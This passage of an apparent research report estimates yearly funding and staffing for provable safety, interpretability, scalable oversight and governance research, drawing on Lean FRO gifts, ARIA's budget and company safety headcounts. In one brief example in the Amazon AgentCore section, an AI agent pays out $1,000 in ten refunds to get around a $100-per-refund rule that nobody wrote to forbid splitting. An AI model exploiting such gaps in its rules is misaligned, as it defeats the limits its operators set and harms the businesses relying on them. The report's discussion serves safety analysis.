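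Other projects serve mathematics more directly. One at MIT will connect a database of number theory to Mathlib, Lean's library of formalised mathematics, according to MIT News. Another, described in Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant*, will link Lean to Macaulay2, a program for algebra. At Imperial College London, Kevin Buzzard is formalising current research mathematics. In Imperial College London's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, the funder mentions stronger hardware and software security among the benefits. AI trained on many formal proofs could plausibly help with this, but a team verifying an operating system would rarely need the theorems themselves.

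Thirteen of the 29 projects, or 45%, are for software verification or shared tools. At the average award of about $620,000, they would have received $8.1 million in total, or $11.2 million if the four unclear projects and the unlisted one also belong in this group. Only one project is clearly about software.

People who care about AI safety disagree about this funding. After Renaissance Philanthropy's launch announcement appeared on an online forum, one reader called AI for mathematics critical to guaranteed safe AI and less risky than most investments in AI capabilities. Others replied that guaranteed safe AI was too speculative to justify the fund. They feared that the fund would draw mathematicians into making AI more capable and perhaps speed up automated AI research. One of them preferred to build the safety guarantees first and add capable AI when it arrived, but the fund's defenders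 thought that building the guarantees would require better AI.

Both sides may have overestimated how much a $9.2 million fund could change. AI companies have since made rapid progress in formal mathematics with their own money. Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, according to a timeline kept by the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. The fund probably did little to speed up such work, so provable safety would have gained stronger AI provers without it. The fund's more lasting contribution is likely to be open tools that companies have less reason to build.

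### How Lean is funded

The "FRO" in Lean FRO stands for focused research organization, a nonprofit set up for a fixed term to build one research tool or dataset. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) explain in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that such tools often go unfunded because universities do not usually provide the engineering teams they require, and investors have little reason to pay for something that everyone can use freely.

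Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and for several years only he and a student, Sebastian Ullrich, wrote its code. As Lean spread, its users expected a more polished product than a research project could provide. In 2023 he and Ullrich founded the Lean FRO under Convergent Research, a nonprofit that raises money for such organisations and handles their administration. Donors fund the Lean FRO for five years. It will then become a permanent foundation like those that support Linux and the programming language Rust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

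The known gifts to the Lean FRO come from charities, a wealthy individual and companies that use Lean.

| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Simons Foundation International | Around 2023 | $5 million |
| Alex Gerko | July 2025 | $5 million |
| Harmonic, an AI mathematics company | February 2026 | $300,000 |
| Amazon | July 2026 | Undisclosed |
| XTX Markets | September 2026 | Undisclosed |

The disclosed gifts add up to $10.3 million. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports that Amazon's gift is the largest in the organisation's history, so it must exceed $5 million and bring the total above $15 million. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Richard Merkin Foundation have also given undisclosed amounts.

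The Lean FRO does not appear to publish a yearly budget, so this is a rough estimate from its staff numbers. A 2025 slide deck by Joachim Breitner, who works there, names 22 people. Convergent Research spent $30.2 million in 2023 and had 146 employees at the end of the year, according to Intellispect, a website that summarises tax filings. That is about $207,000 per employee, so 22 people would cost roughly $4.5 million a year. The true figure could be lower, since some of Convergent Research's other projects do laboratory biology, which is expensive, and de Moura has a job at Amazon.

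Convergent Research's income would be a poor substitute for this estimate because the money was for all its projects. Its 2023 income of $100.2 million, more than three times what it spent, may also include pledges payable over several years, since American nonprofits generally record a firm pledge as income in the year the donor makes it.

Gerko's $5 million was half of a $10 million donation. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, the Lean FRO's half would help people move between ordinary language and formal proofs. The organisation set up a new team for this kind of work, which is meant to produce an interface that combines the two. The interface could be useful for provable safety because the people who know what "safe" means in a hospital or a factory seldom read Lean and need some other way to check that a formal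 specification matches what they meant.

The other $5 million created the Mathlib Initiative. Mathlib contains over a million lines of mathematics, and volunteers used to review every addition. The initiative hires professional reviewers so that the library can grow faster. Much of the library is too abstract for engineers to need, but it also covers probability theory. Mirco Giacobbe's certificates for ARIA, which put an upper bound on the chance that a system with random behaviour becomes unsafe, depend on theorems from probability theory. A team checking such certificates in Lean could start from the theorems in Mathlib.

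Renaissance Philanthropy houses both the Mathlib Initiative and the AI for Math Fund, but Gerko's $10 million is separate from the fund's $31.5 million. He and his firm, XTX Markets, have committed at least $41.5 million to AI for mathematics and Lean. The firm's news page also lists £26 million for pure mathematics in British universities and $40 million for talented young mathematicians and scientists, neither of which counts as adjacent funding.

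In 2021 the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre devoted to Lean, more than any single disclosed donation to the Lean FRO. The university may still be spending the gift, but without a stated period, the share that counts as current funding cannot be determined.

### Investment in theorem-proving companies

Pramaana Labs, which uses Lean for formal verification, launched publicly in June 2026 with $27 million from the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, according to the Lean FRO's timeline. That is almost as much as the AI for Math Fund has committed in total. Harmonic, Axiom, Theorem and Math, Inc. also build AI theorem provers or tools for verified code, so this round is only a small part of what investors have put into the field.

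Provable safety is at most one of these companies' aims. Harmonic wants its model, Aristotle, to give reliable answers, and uses Lean to check them. Axiom has a project to formalise economic theory. A customer that buys verified code from such a company gets a mathematical guarantee, but the investors were funding a product they hoped would make a profit.

Capital raised is also very different from research spending. A company that raises $27 million might expect it to last three years, or an average of $9 million a year. If half of that went to sales, offices and administration, the company would spend $4.5 million a year on research. The real figure could be higher or lower, since private companies rarely publish how quickly they spend their money or on what.

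Adding up the amounts in company announcements can overstate funding. Some announcements give the total a company has raised since its founding, which includes rounds already announced. Part of a round may also go to early shareholders who sell their shares, rather than to the company. Donations can cause double counting too. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* announces a gift from a company funded by investors, so adding Harmonic's capital to the Lean FRO's income could count the $300,000 twice.

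A valuation is even less informative because it reflects what investors expect the company to earn. If investors paid $27 million for a tenth of a company, they would value the whole company at $270 million, although it had received only $27 million. If later investors paid twice as much per share, the existing shares would double in value without anyone doing more research. The same problems apply to investment figures for companies that sell interpretability tools.

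### AI companies' own work on proof

The largest private spending on formal proof may come from companies that do not need to raise money for it separately. Google DeepMind has developed provers based on Lean since at least 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish Lean proofs of new mathematical results. None of them appears to publish a budget for this work, and the costs would be hard to separate because the same training run can improve a model at both formal proof and ordinary programming.

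Amazon's use of Lean is closer to provable safety. Its AgentCore service lets customers set rules for an AI agent, such as a ban on refunds above $100. Customers write these rules in a language that Amazon has proved correct using Lean. This helps ensure that the system applies each rule as written, whatever the agent tries to do.

Formal verification does not make a rule a good one. An agent limited to $100 per refund could still pay out $1,000 in ten parts if nobody had forbidden splitting refunds. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, told Computer Weekly that the scariest failures come from gaps like this, where an agent is allowed to do something its designers never intended. He believes that formal verification removes the risk, but it can do so only if someone has first stated what the rules are supposed to prevent.

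Amazon's donation to the Lean FRO is better treated as adjacent funding than as core funding, because it supports Lean for every user. Cook and his colleague Shawn Bice gave agent safety as a major reason for the donation, so part of it could be counted as core, but they also hoped it would make proof accessible to all developers. Amazon has not disclosed the amount, so the choice does not yet affect any total.

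The companies' outside grants are easier to see but small. Amazon Science's *Fall 2025 Amazon Research Awards recipients announced* lists 70 awards under six calls, one of them for automated reasoning. Dominik Schreiber, who works on solving satisfiability problems on many computers at once, received $80,000 in cash and $40,000 in cloud credits, according to SAtRes' *Amazon Research Award for Resource-Efficient SAT in HPC & Clouds* (2026). If a sixth of the 70 awards were for automated reasoning and each was worth the same $120,000, they would total about $1.4 million.

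A more prominent donation has even less to do with safety. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million. The money will mainly support workshops, conferences and special programmes, some of them to help mathematicians understand AI-generated results. Anthropic's share includes computing and access to Claude, and Anthropic can choose the price at which it values that access. The effort will fund few tools that a provable safety team could reuse, so this report counts none of the $15 million as adjacent funding.

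### Three rules for adjacent funding

The simplest rule is to count no adjacent funding. XTX Markets would presumably have supported AI for mathematics even if nobody had proposed guaranteed safe AI, so its funding is little evidence of how much anyone wants to spend on provable safety. Leaving it out also treats the four areas equally, since nobody counts the cost of general neural network software as interpretability funding, even though interpretability researchers depend on it. But this rule understates the resources available for provable safety, because its researchers can use Lean without paying for it.

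The second rule counts a stated fraction of the funding as safety funding. Based on the sorting of the AI for Math Fund's projects, that fraction could be 45%, the share that went to software verification or shared proof tools. This rule partly counts useful tools without treating a mathematics benchmark as safety research. Readers who disagree with the fraction can use another.

The fraction is still only a convention. It assumes that useful projects received average grants, and it fits some recipients better than others. For example, a safety team can use all of Lean without leaving less of it for mathematicians, so no percentage of Lean's budget measures what the team gains.

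The best argument for counting all of this money as provable safety funding is that, if Lean did not exist, provable safety researchers would have to build something like it or do without. Its full cost therefore gives some idea of the resources behind their work. But mathematicians and cryptographers could claim the same money for the same reason, and the totals for all the fields would then add up to far more than was spent. The full amount is useful mainly as an upper limit on provable safety funding from these sources.

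The table applies the rules to disclosed gifts since 2023. It gives totals rather than yearly averages because the donors did not say what period most of the Lean and Mathlib money covers.

| Recipient | None ($ million) | 45% ($ million) | All ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Math Fund | 0 | 14.2 | 31.5 |
| Lean FRO | 0 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mathlib Initiative | 0 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **21.1** | **46.8** |

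Adjacent funding from these sources adds 27% to ARIA's £59 million ($79 million) under the second rule and 59% under the third. The full count would be higher if Amazon and XTX Markets disclosed their latest gifts, and higher still if it included DARPA's proof programmes.

All three columns exclude private investment because capital raised is not research spending. Including the $27 million raised by one company, Pramaana Labs, would increase the last column's total to $73.8 million, nearly as much as ARIA's whole programme, even though the company's research budget is unknown.

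## Company spending estimated from staff numbers

AI companies employ many of the leading researchers in interpretability and scalable oversight, but none of them appears to publish a safety budget. Google DeepMind's stated spending for 2024 was £1.3 billion, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). That figure leaves out most of the cost of the company's Gemini models, and it does not separate safety research from everything else. Outsiders therefore have to estimate a company's safety spending from the number of people who work on safety. The usual formula is:

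annual spending = staff × average salary × overhead multiplier + extra computing

The multiplier covers taxes, benefits, offices, travel and a modest amount of computing. For example, 20 researchers with an average salary of $300,000 and a multiplier of 2 cost $12 million a year. If they also use $5 million of computing beyond what the multiplier covers, the total is $17 million. The formula multiplies three uncertain numbers, so if each is 50% too high, the product is about 3.4 times the true value.

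### McAleese's model

McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the source of the 2024 grant tally, also estimates what four companies spent on safety. He asked what each company's safety team would cost if the team were a nonprofit. The team sizes and salaries he used date from 2023.

| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
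| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 1.6–15 |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | 2.9–20 |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | 6.2–32 |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 1.2–5.5 |

McAleese took the multiplier from the tax returns of two nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent 1.6 times its wage bill, and Redwood Research spent 3.3 times. He used 2 as a rule of thumb, although his cost for Anthropic is lower than the $720,000 that doubling the salary would give. A researcher on $290,000 would cost $464,000 at MIRI's ratio and $957,000 at Redwood's. Computing costs may explain part of the gap, because Redwood runs experiments on AI models while MIRI was known for mathematical theory. Company safety teams resemble Redwood more than MIRI, so a multiplier of 2 is probably too low for them.

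The total in McAleese's model was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Multiplying the middle of each team range by the cost per person gives $30.5 million. The low ends for the four companies add up to $11.9 million and the high ends to $72.5 million. McAleese's range is narrower because in his model an overestimate for one company often offsets an underestimate for another. That would not hold if he undercounted every team for the same reason, such as companies not listing their safety staff publicly. He thought the total was probably conservative, because companies like OpenAI spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

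The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic had 164 employees in McAleese's table and has since grown more than tenfold. Conjecture is still active, but Arb Research found no public technical safety work from it in the year to November 2025.

### Updating the estimate for 2026

The best recent count of safety staff comes from Parmy Olson's newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). When the companies declined to give her their numbers, Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai found 373 people out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

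Anthropic employed 119 of the 373 people. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, lists about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, and is the only available source for those two figures. That leaves about 51 at Google DeepMind. The table multiplies these numbers by McAleese's costs per person, on the assumption that xAI's costs match OpenAI's.

| Company | Safety staff | Cost per person | Spending ($ million) |
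|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 | $600,000 | 120.0 |
| Anthropic | 119 | $600,000 | 71.4 |
| Google DeepMind | About 51 | $400,000 | 20.4 |
| xAI | About 3 | $600,000 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **373** | | **213.6** |

The total is nearly seven times McAleese's. The evidence for how staff are split between companies is weak, but this hardly affects the total, since 373 people at $600,000 each would cost $224 million. The total depends much more on who counts as safety staff. Glass.ai deliberately searched widely, and its count includes computer security, work to prevent harm to users' mental health, temporary fellows, and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Much of this falls outside interpretability, oversight and governance research. McAleese counted only research teams concerned with advanced AI, so part of the apparent growth comes from Glass.ai's broader definition.

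The companies, however, think the count is too low. Anthropic told Olson that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety is part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing. Neither they nor Google DeepMind offered a better figure, so their objections don't show how large any undercount is.

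Arb Research estimates that Anthropic's safety team makes up less than 5% of its staff. Olson put Anthropic's total headcount at roughly 2,000 in an earlier column, excerpted in the blog post *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), so 5% would be about 100 people. Glass.ai's estimate of 119 people on the safety team is about 6%. The two estimates are close, but both rely on public information and could miss the same people.

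For Google DeepMind, Arb Research's limit is 3%. If safety staff cost as much as everyone else, 3% of £1.3 billion is £39 million ($52 million), two and a half times the figure in the table. Neither estimate is clearly better, because this one assumes that spending is proportional to staff, and the one in the table relies on old salaries and a number found by subtraction.

No comparable source for 2026 pay seems to exist. Competition for AI researchers has probably raised salaries since 2023, and many employees receive much of their pay in shares. Whether shares count as safety spending is debatable, because they cost the company no cash but a nonprofit hiring the same people would have to compete with that pay. The next table shows how the total changes with the assumptions about staff and pay.

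| Assumption | Staff | Cost per person | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of those counted do relevant research | 187 | $600,000 | 112 |
| The count is right and costs are unchanged | 373 | $400,000–600,000 | 214 |
| The count misses a third of the staff and costs have doubled | 560 | $1.2 million | 672 |

Even the lowest estimate is almost five times ARIA's yearly average of $23 million. None of the three estimates includes computing costs beyond what the multiplier covers, which could be a serious omission. If a researcher runs 64 AI chips continuously for a year at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, the computing costs $1.1 million, nearly twice the $600,000 for the researcher. As AI agents take over more research tasks, spending will shift further from salaries to computing, and headcounts will become a worse guide to total spending.

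In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team over four years, the best-known company promise of computing for safety research. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and Arb Research lists no named successor. No large AI company appears to have published a figure for its safety computing in 2025 or 2026.

Another problem is whether to count the staff who train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Arb Research calls this work "iterative alignment" and estimates that more than 500 people do it "in some sense", which is more than Glass.ai's entire count. At $600,000 each, they would add at least $300 million. This training makes models both safer and easier to sell, so companies would pay for most of it even if they had no concern about catastrophic risk. It also falls outside the four areas compared here, except where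 researchers develop new methods of supervision. It is therefore reasonable to leave it out, but a company that claimed to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety could be including it.

### What the company teams work on

The names of companies' safety teams give some idea of how the companies divide their safety spending. Of the 13 teams Arb Research lists at Anthropic, the Interpretability and Model Psychiatry teams are closest to interpretability research, and the Scalable Alignment and Control teams are closest to oversight research. The others include teams for testing models, shaping their character and preventing misuse. Google DeepMind has teams for interpretability and for "amplified oversight", its term for scalable oversight. OpenAI has interpretability and safety oversight groups within its larger Safety Systems department.

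If Anthropic's 119 people were spread evenly over its 13 teams, each team would have about nine members and cost $5.5 million a year. The two interpretability teams would together cost about $11 million, as would the two oversight teams. The real interpretability figure is probably higher, since Anthropic is known for this research and publishes a lot of it. Even $11 million is ten times what the Beneficial AI Foundation and Atlas Computing together spend in a year.

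None of the teams that Arb Research lists at these companies has formal guarantees in its name. The companies' results in formal mathematics show that some employees work on proof, but they seem to do so as part of making models more capable. At Meta, safety is "integrated into" capabilities research, so even a complete list of its teams would not show how many people work on safety.

### Counting researchers by agenda

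The most detailed estimate of how many people work in each area also comes from Arb Research. Its review covers technical AI safety from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025 and divides the field into about 70 research agendas. For many of these, Arb estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two people who each spend half their time on an agenda as one FTE. Its estimate for guaranteed safe AI is 10–100 FTEs.

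The review's "white-box" section covers interpretability. The estimates for all 14 of its agendas add up to 384–934 FTEs. Reverse engineering and sparse coding have the most papers. Reverse engineering tries to work out the algorithm that a trained model has learned, while sparse coding separates the activity inside a model into patterns that people can recognise, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

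| Agenda | FTEs | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts | 50–100 | 11 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Other interpretability | 30–60 | 19 |
| Data attribution | 30–60 | 12 |
| Eight smaller agendas | 94–354 | 80 |
| **All 14 agendas** | **384–934** | **202** |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 | 5 |

Taken at face value, the staff estimates imply that interpretability has between about 4 and 93 times as many researchers as guaranteed safe AI. The lower ratio compares 384 people with 100, and the upper compares 934 with 10.

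Arb Research says its researchers are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. Because they used only public information, they expect their figures to be off by an unknown factor. They explain in detail how they collected papers but do not give a method for the FTE estimates. They also used language models to sort links, and a reader from AE Studio, a company with an entry in the review, pointed out that three titles listed as its work were invented, although the links led to real papers. This suggests that some details went unchecked, even though Arb Research sent the draft to outside researchers for comment.

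Adding up the agendas probably counts many people more than once. Arb Research says that people and work can appear under several headings. It lists Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, under lie detection, model diffing (finding what changes inside a model when developers train it further) and at least two other headings. Nothing suggests that Arb Research divided each person's time between headings, which would have kept a total in FTEs correct. The entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability also have the same estimate and seemingly the same leading names. If they describe the same people, removing one lowers the total to 354–874.

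A rough count by organisation supports a much lower figure. In 2025 the organisations that worked mainly on interpretability had around 120 staff, including 40 safety researchers at Anthropic. The true total is higher because this count leaves out interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and many universities. But the same kind of count gives only about 620 people in all of technical AI safety, and it is unlikely that most of them worked on interpretability.

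If the average person appears under two headings, the true range is 192–467 people. If Arb Research's estimate for reverse engineering is right, that heading alone has at least 100 people. A range of about 100 to 470 is therefore safer than the simple sum.

The bottom of the range for guaranteed safe AI also looks wrong. ARIA was funding 22 theory projects by 2025, and if each supported only one full-time person, they would account for 22 FTEs, not counting the pilots or the nonprofits. However, the entry includes LawZero, which belongs mostly under oversight and whose main approach has a separate entry in the review. Between 30 and 100 FTEs seems more likely than about 10. Comparing the 30 to 100 range with the lower range for interpretability gives a ratio between 1 and 16.

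The review's figures are less useful for scalable oversight because several of the main agendas have no estimate. Two of these, debate and using existing models to align new ones, have 18 papers between them. The review has estimates only for control, monitoring a model's written reasoning, using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems, and these total 18–180 FTEs.

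The gaps probably exist because much of this research takes place inside large companies, where the same employees may design an oversight method, use it to train a commercial model and test the result. Public information rarely shows how they divide their time. Treating a missing estimate as zero would wrongly make spending on oversight look about as small as spending on provable safety.

### Converting staff to money

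Estimating spending from these ranges requires a cost per person, which depends on the type of employer, and the two areas have different employers. Convergent Research, the nonprofit behind the Lean FRO, spent about $207,000 per employee in 2023, so $200,000 is a reasonable round figure for a nonprofit. For a large AI company, the estimate uses McAleese's figure of $600,000. The table uses Arb Research's original FTE ranges.

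| Cost per person | Provable safety ($ million) | Interpretability ($ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 in both areas | 2–20 | 77–187 | 4–93 |
| $600,000 in both areas | 6–60 | 230–560 | 4–93 |
| $200,000 in provable safety, $600,000 in interpretability | 2–20 | 230–560 | 12–280 |

The ratio triples in the last row, although the amount of research is unchanged. Some difference in pay is realistic, since universities and nonprofits do most of the work on provable safety and AI companies employ many interpretability researchers. But the row overstates the difference by assuming that every interpretability researcher works at a company. The resulting estimate for interpretability is at least $230 million, more than the $214 million estimated for all safety staff at the four companies in Glass.ai's count.

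If half of the interpretability researchers worked in companies, the average cost per researcher would be $400,000 a year and the field would cost $154–374 million a year. A lower headcount of 100–470 people would reduce that to $40–188 million. Provable safety would cost $6–20 million, assuming 30–100 people at $200,000 each. Using the lower headcount, interpretability would cost 2–31 times as much as provable safety and have 1–16 times as many people.

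Spending shows what companies are willing to pay for an area, whereas headcount better measures how much work people do in it. A company researcher who costs three times as much as a university researcher may be more productive, partly because of better access to models and computing, but there is no reason to expect exactly three times the output.

ARIA's budget is a check on Arb Research's provable safety estimate. It averages $23 million a year, which would pay for 115 people at $200,000 each, slightly more than the top of Arb's range. But the programme was still growing in 2025, and its theory projects and pilots had a combined ceiling of £8.9 million ($12 million), enough for about 60 people. The review does not count the cybersecurity teams that ARIA chose in 2026, because they came too late and because it excludes automated cybersecurity. The budget and the staff estimate are therefore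 roughly consistent for 2025, but the FTE range may be too low for 2026.

### Papers as a cross-check

Arb Research lists 5 papers and other outputs for guaranteed safe AI, 33 for reverse engineering and 44 for sparse coding. Reverse engineering has 100–200 FTEs, so it produced between 0.17 and 0.33 listed outputs per FTE. At that rate, five outputs would take 15 to 30 FTEs. At the higher rate for sparse coding, they would take 6 to 11. The output counts therefore suggest that staffing for guaranteed safe AI is in the lower part of its estimated range, while ARIA's budget suggests the upper part.

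The budget is better evidence here because the search for papers was poorly suited to formal methods. Arb Research searched the academic literature for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability", and a paper on certificates for systems with random behaviour might use none of these terms. Teams in provable safety also produce software, specifications and verified code, which they may release without a paper. Many of ARIA's projects were less than 18 months old when the review closed, so some would not have had time to publish.

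The count for sparse coding may have the opposite bias, because one student can run a new experiment in a few weeks once a company or university has released a trained model and the tools for examining it. The same paper can also appear under two agendas, as when a study of crosscoders, which are tools for comparing the insides of two models, counts toward both sparse coding and model diffing. The 202 white-box entries therefore represent fewer than 202 papers, and 40 times as many entries does not mean 40 times as much research or money.

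### Interpretability start-ups

Investors have put money into interpretability as well as theorem proving. Goodfire, the best-known interpretability company, makes tools for examining and changing the internal workings of AI models. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and reportedly another $150 million in early 2026. Together these rounds total more than twice ARIA's £59 million ($79 million).

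Goodfire's yearly research spending is much smaller. It had about 29 staff in 2025, who would cost $8.7 million a year at the $300,000 per person that McAleese used for Conjecture, or $17.4 million at $600,000. The first funding round alone would have paid for a company of that size for three to six years, although a start-up that raises so much usually plans to grow.

Some of Goodfire's research also has little to do with AI safety. It has worked with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, to study what a model trained on DNA had learned. The methods are similar to those safety researchers use, so the work is adjacent to safety, as funding for Lean is. If a count of provable safety leaves out investment in theorem-proving companies, a fair comparison must leave out Goodfire too. Including both would probably still favour the theorem-proving companies, because there are more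 of them.

Other interpretability start-ups, such as Guide Labs and Tilde, had about five people each in 2025, so together they would add $2–6 million a year. Transluce is a nonprofit with about 15 people, so it belongs with the grant recipients. At $200,000 each, its staff would cost $3 million a year.

### Company policy staff

Arb Research's review excludes policy work, so it does not estimate full-time-equivalent staff for governance research. By a rough outside estimate, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had about ten governance staff in 2025. At McAleese's staff costs, they would come to $10 million a year, close to GovAI's total spending of $11.9 million.

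Company policy staff spend only part of their time on research. They also meet legislators, answer consultations and write internal rules such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. New laws have added to these duties. Of the five large companies Arb Research covers, it lists California's SB 53 as an obligation for all five and the European Union's code of practice for four, although xAI accepted only the code's safety chapter. If a quarter of the staff's time went to research that outsiders could read and use, the two companies would contribute about $2.5 million.

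Some of the governance research done inside companies is substantial. Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, now works at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic has a Societal Impacts team that studies how people use its models and how the models affect society. Researchers inside a company can see usage data and unreleased models that a think tank cannot. They also have a stake in the rules they study, and their employer can decide what they publish. Company spending on lobbying regulators or complying with their rules does not count as governance research, and neither does the cost of running a regulator.

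## The four areas side by side under different counting rules

If only grants and public programmes count, provable safety appears to get more money each year than interpretability or governance research. This is largely because ARIA publishes one budget with a clear purpose, while many other funders give general support that nobody can sort by area. If the count also includes AI companies' own researchers, interpretability and scalable oversight probably get more than provable safety.

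The table gives yearly ranges in millions of dollars under four counting rules. The "Grants and programmes" column covers core grants and public programmes only. The next column removes ARIA's cybersecurity projects from that figure. The last two columns of figures add either adjacent funding or the estimated cost of companies' safety staff to the "Grants and programmes" figure. A cell is empty where no defensible figure exists.

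| Area | Grants and programmes | Without ARIA's cybersecurity | With adjacent funding | With company staff | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable safety | 24–27 | 15–19 | 30–42 | At least 24 | Good for ARIA's budget, but DARPA's is missing |
| Interpretability | 3–17 | 3–17 | | 14–50 | Weak: few labelled grants, team sizes assumed |
| Scalable oversight | Up to 39 | Up to 39 | | 11–72 | Weak: depends on one grant and assumed team sizes |
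| Governance research | 10–17 | 10–17 | | 12–27 | Fair, but Coefficient Giving's policy grants are missing |

The figures for provable safety combine ARIA's yearly average with the $1.1 million that the Beneficial AI Foundation and Atlas Computing spend. ARIA's average is $23 million if its budget is £59 million and $26 million if it is £67.5 million. Removing the £22 million for cybersecurity lowers that average to $14–17 million. Including adjacent funding for the AI for Math Fund and the Lean FRO adds $15 million a year, or $7 million if only 45% of it counts.

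For interpretability, the low figure consists of Transluce's estimated staff costs and one Survival and Flourishing Fund grant. The high figure adds $13 million from Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for technical research, on the assumption that all 21 research areas received equal amounts and that seven of them covered interpretability. The real split was probably uneven, and some of those grants may last more than a year.

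Scalable oversight has no low figure in the first column because, under a narrow definition, no grant recipient clearly specialises in it. Redwood Research's grant averages $35 million a year, but it counts only if oversight includes AI control. Two research areas in Open Philanthropy's call add about $4 million. The range leaves out the $160 million grant to Resolution, which has no stated period. If Resolution spent it all on oversight, evenly over five years, the area would gain $32 million a year and rank first even without company spending.

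The range for governance research is GovAI's spending plus $4.7 million in Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to other governance research groups. The low end includes only the roughly $5 million GovAI spent on research, and the high end includes its full $11.9 million in spending.

Spending on companies' safety staff is the hardest to divide among the four areas. Anthropic has 13 safety teams, two working on interpretability and two on oversight, so splitting its staff evenly across them gives each of those areas about $11 million a year. Applying the same proportions to the $214 million estimated for four companies gives each area $33 million. OpenAI and Google DeepMind add $2.5–10 million for governance research, depending on how much of their policy staff's time counts as research.

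Arb Research's staff estimates would put interpretability at $40–188 million and provable safety at $6–20 million. The table omits these estimates because Arb Research gives no method for them, but they suggest that the table's interpretability figures are too low.

### Which rules change the ranking

Without the cybersecurity projects, provable safety no longer has a clear lead over governance research. Its funding range still starts and ends higher, but the two ranges overlap. The governance figure is also incomplete. If Coefficient Giving's missing policy grants came to $10 million a year, governance research would receive $20–27 million and move ahead of provable safety.

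Adding adjacent funding widens the gap between those two areas without changing their order. The comparison is unfair because nobody has made a similar count for the other areas. Governance researchers, for example, draw on publicly funded work in law and political science. The adjacent column is useful only for seeing how large the provable safety total can get.

Counting company staff is the rule most likely to change the ranking, though the ranges overlap too much to show that it does. The low figures for interpretability and oversight include only Anthropic's teams, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have such teams too. Anthropic's teams are also probably larger than assumed in the table. In a rough count for 2025, 40 of its safety researchers were classed under interpretability. At $600,000 each, they would cost $24 million, which would raise the low total for interpretability to $27 million,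 equal to the high figure for provable safety under the same rule.

The companies' own spending on AI theorem provers would mostly count as adjacent funding, so including it could greatly increase the combined total for provable safety but barely change the core total.

### Adding ARIA to the 2024 tally

McAleese's grant tally for 2024 came to $111 million, excluding ARIA. Adding ARIA's average of $23 million brings the total to $134 million, 17% of it from this one funder. Very little of the other $111 million is clearly for provable safety.

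The 17% is an illustration, not an estimate, because the two figures cover different years and most of the spending behind ARIA's average comes late in the programme. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) puts spending on "Mathematics for Safe AI", the research area that then contained Safeguarded AI, at only £2.3 million in the year to March 2025 and £14.6 million the following year. Using the £2.3 million figure, which covers the period closest to 2024, lowers ARIA's share of the 2024 total to less than 3%.

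| ARIA's contribution | Other funding | ARIA's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| $23 million, yearly average | $111 million, tally for 2024 | 17% |
| $3.1 million, spent in 2024–25 | $111 million, tally for 2024 | 2.7% |
| $19.5 million, spent in 2025–26 | $490 million, listed funders in 2025 | 3.8% |
| $23 million, yearly average | $1.8 billion, expected in 2026 | 1.3% |

The other rows have problems too. McAleese's tally mostly records grants when funders award them, whereas ARIA records spending as recipients do the work. The larger totals for 2025 and 2026 also cover a wider range of activities. Even so, ARIA's share is probably a few per cent in any year where the figures are roughly comparable.

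None of these percentages measures provable safety's share of research funding, because the totals include evaluations and other work outside the four areas, and ARIA's programme also funds some oversight and governance research. Quoting 17% as provable safety's share of all AI safety funding would misstate the year, the funders and the research covered.

### Dependence on one programme

ARIA supplies about 95% of the money in the "Grants and programmes" figure for provable safety. Without ARIA's money, only the two nonprofits' $1.1 million would remain, and provable safety would fall below interpretability and governance research under every rule except the one that adds funding for mathematics and Lean. Similarly, Redwood Research's grant makes up about 90% of the high figure for scalable oversight in the same column.

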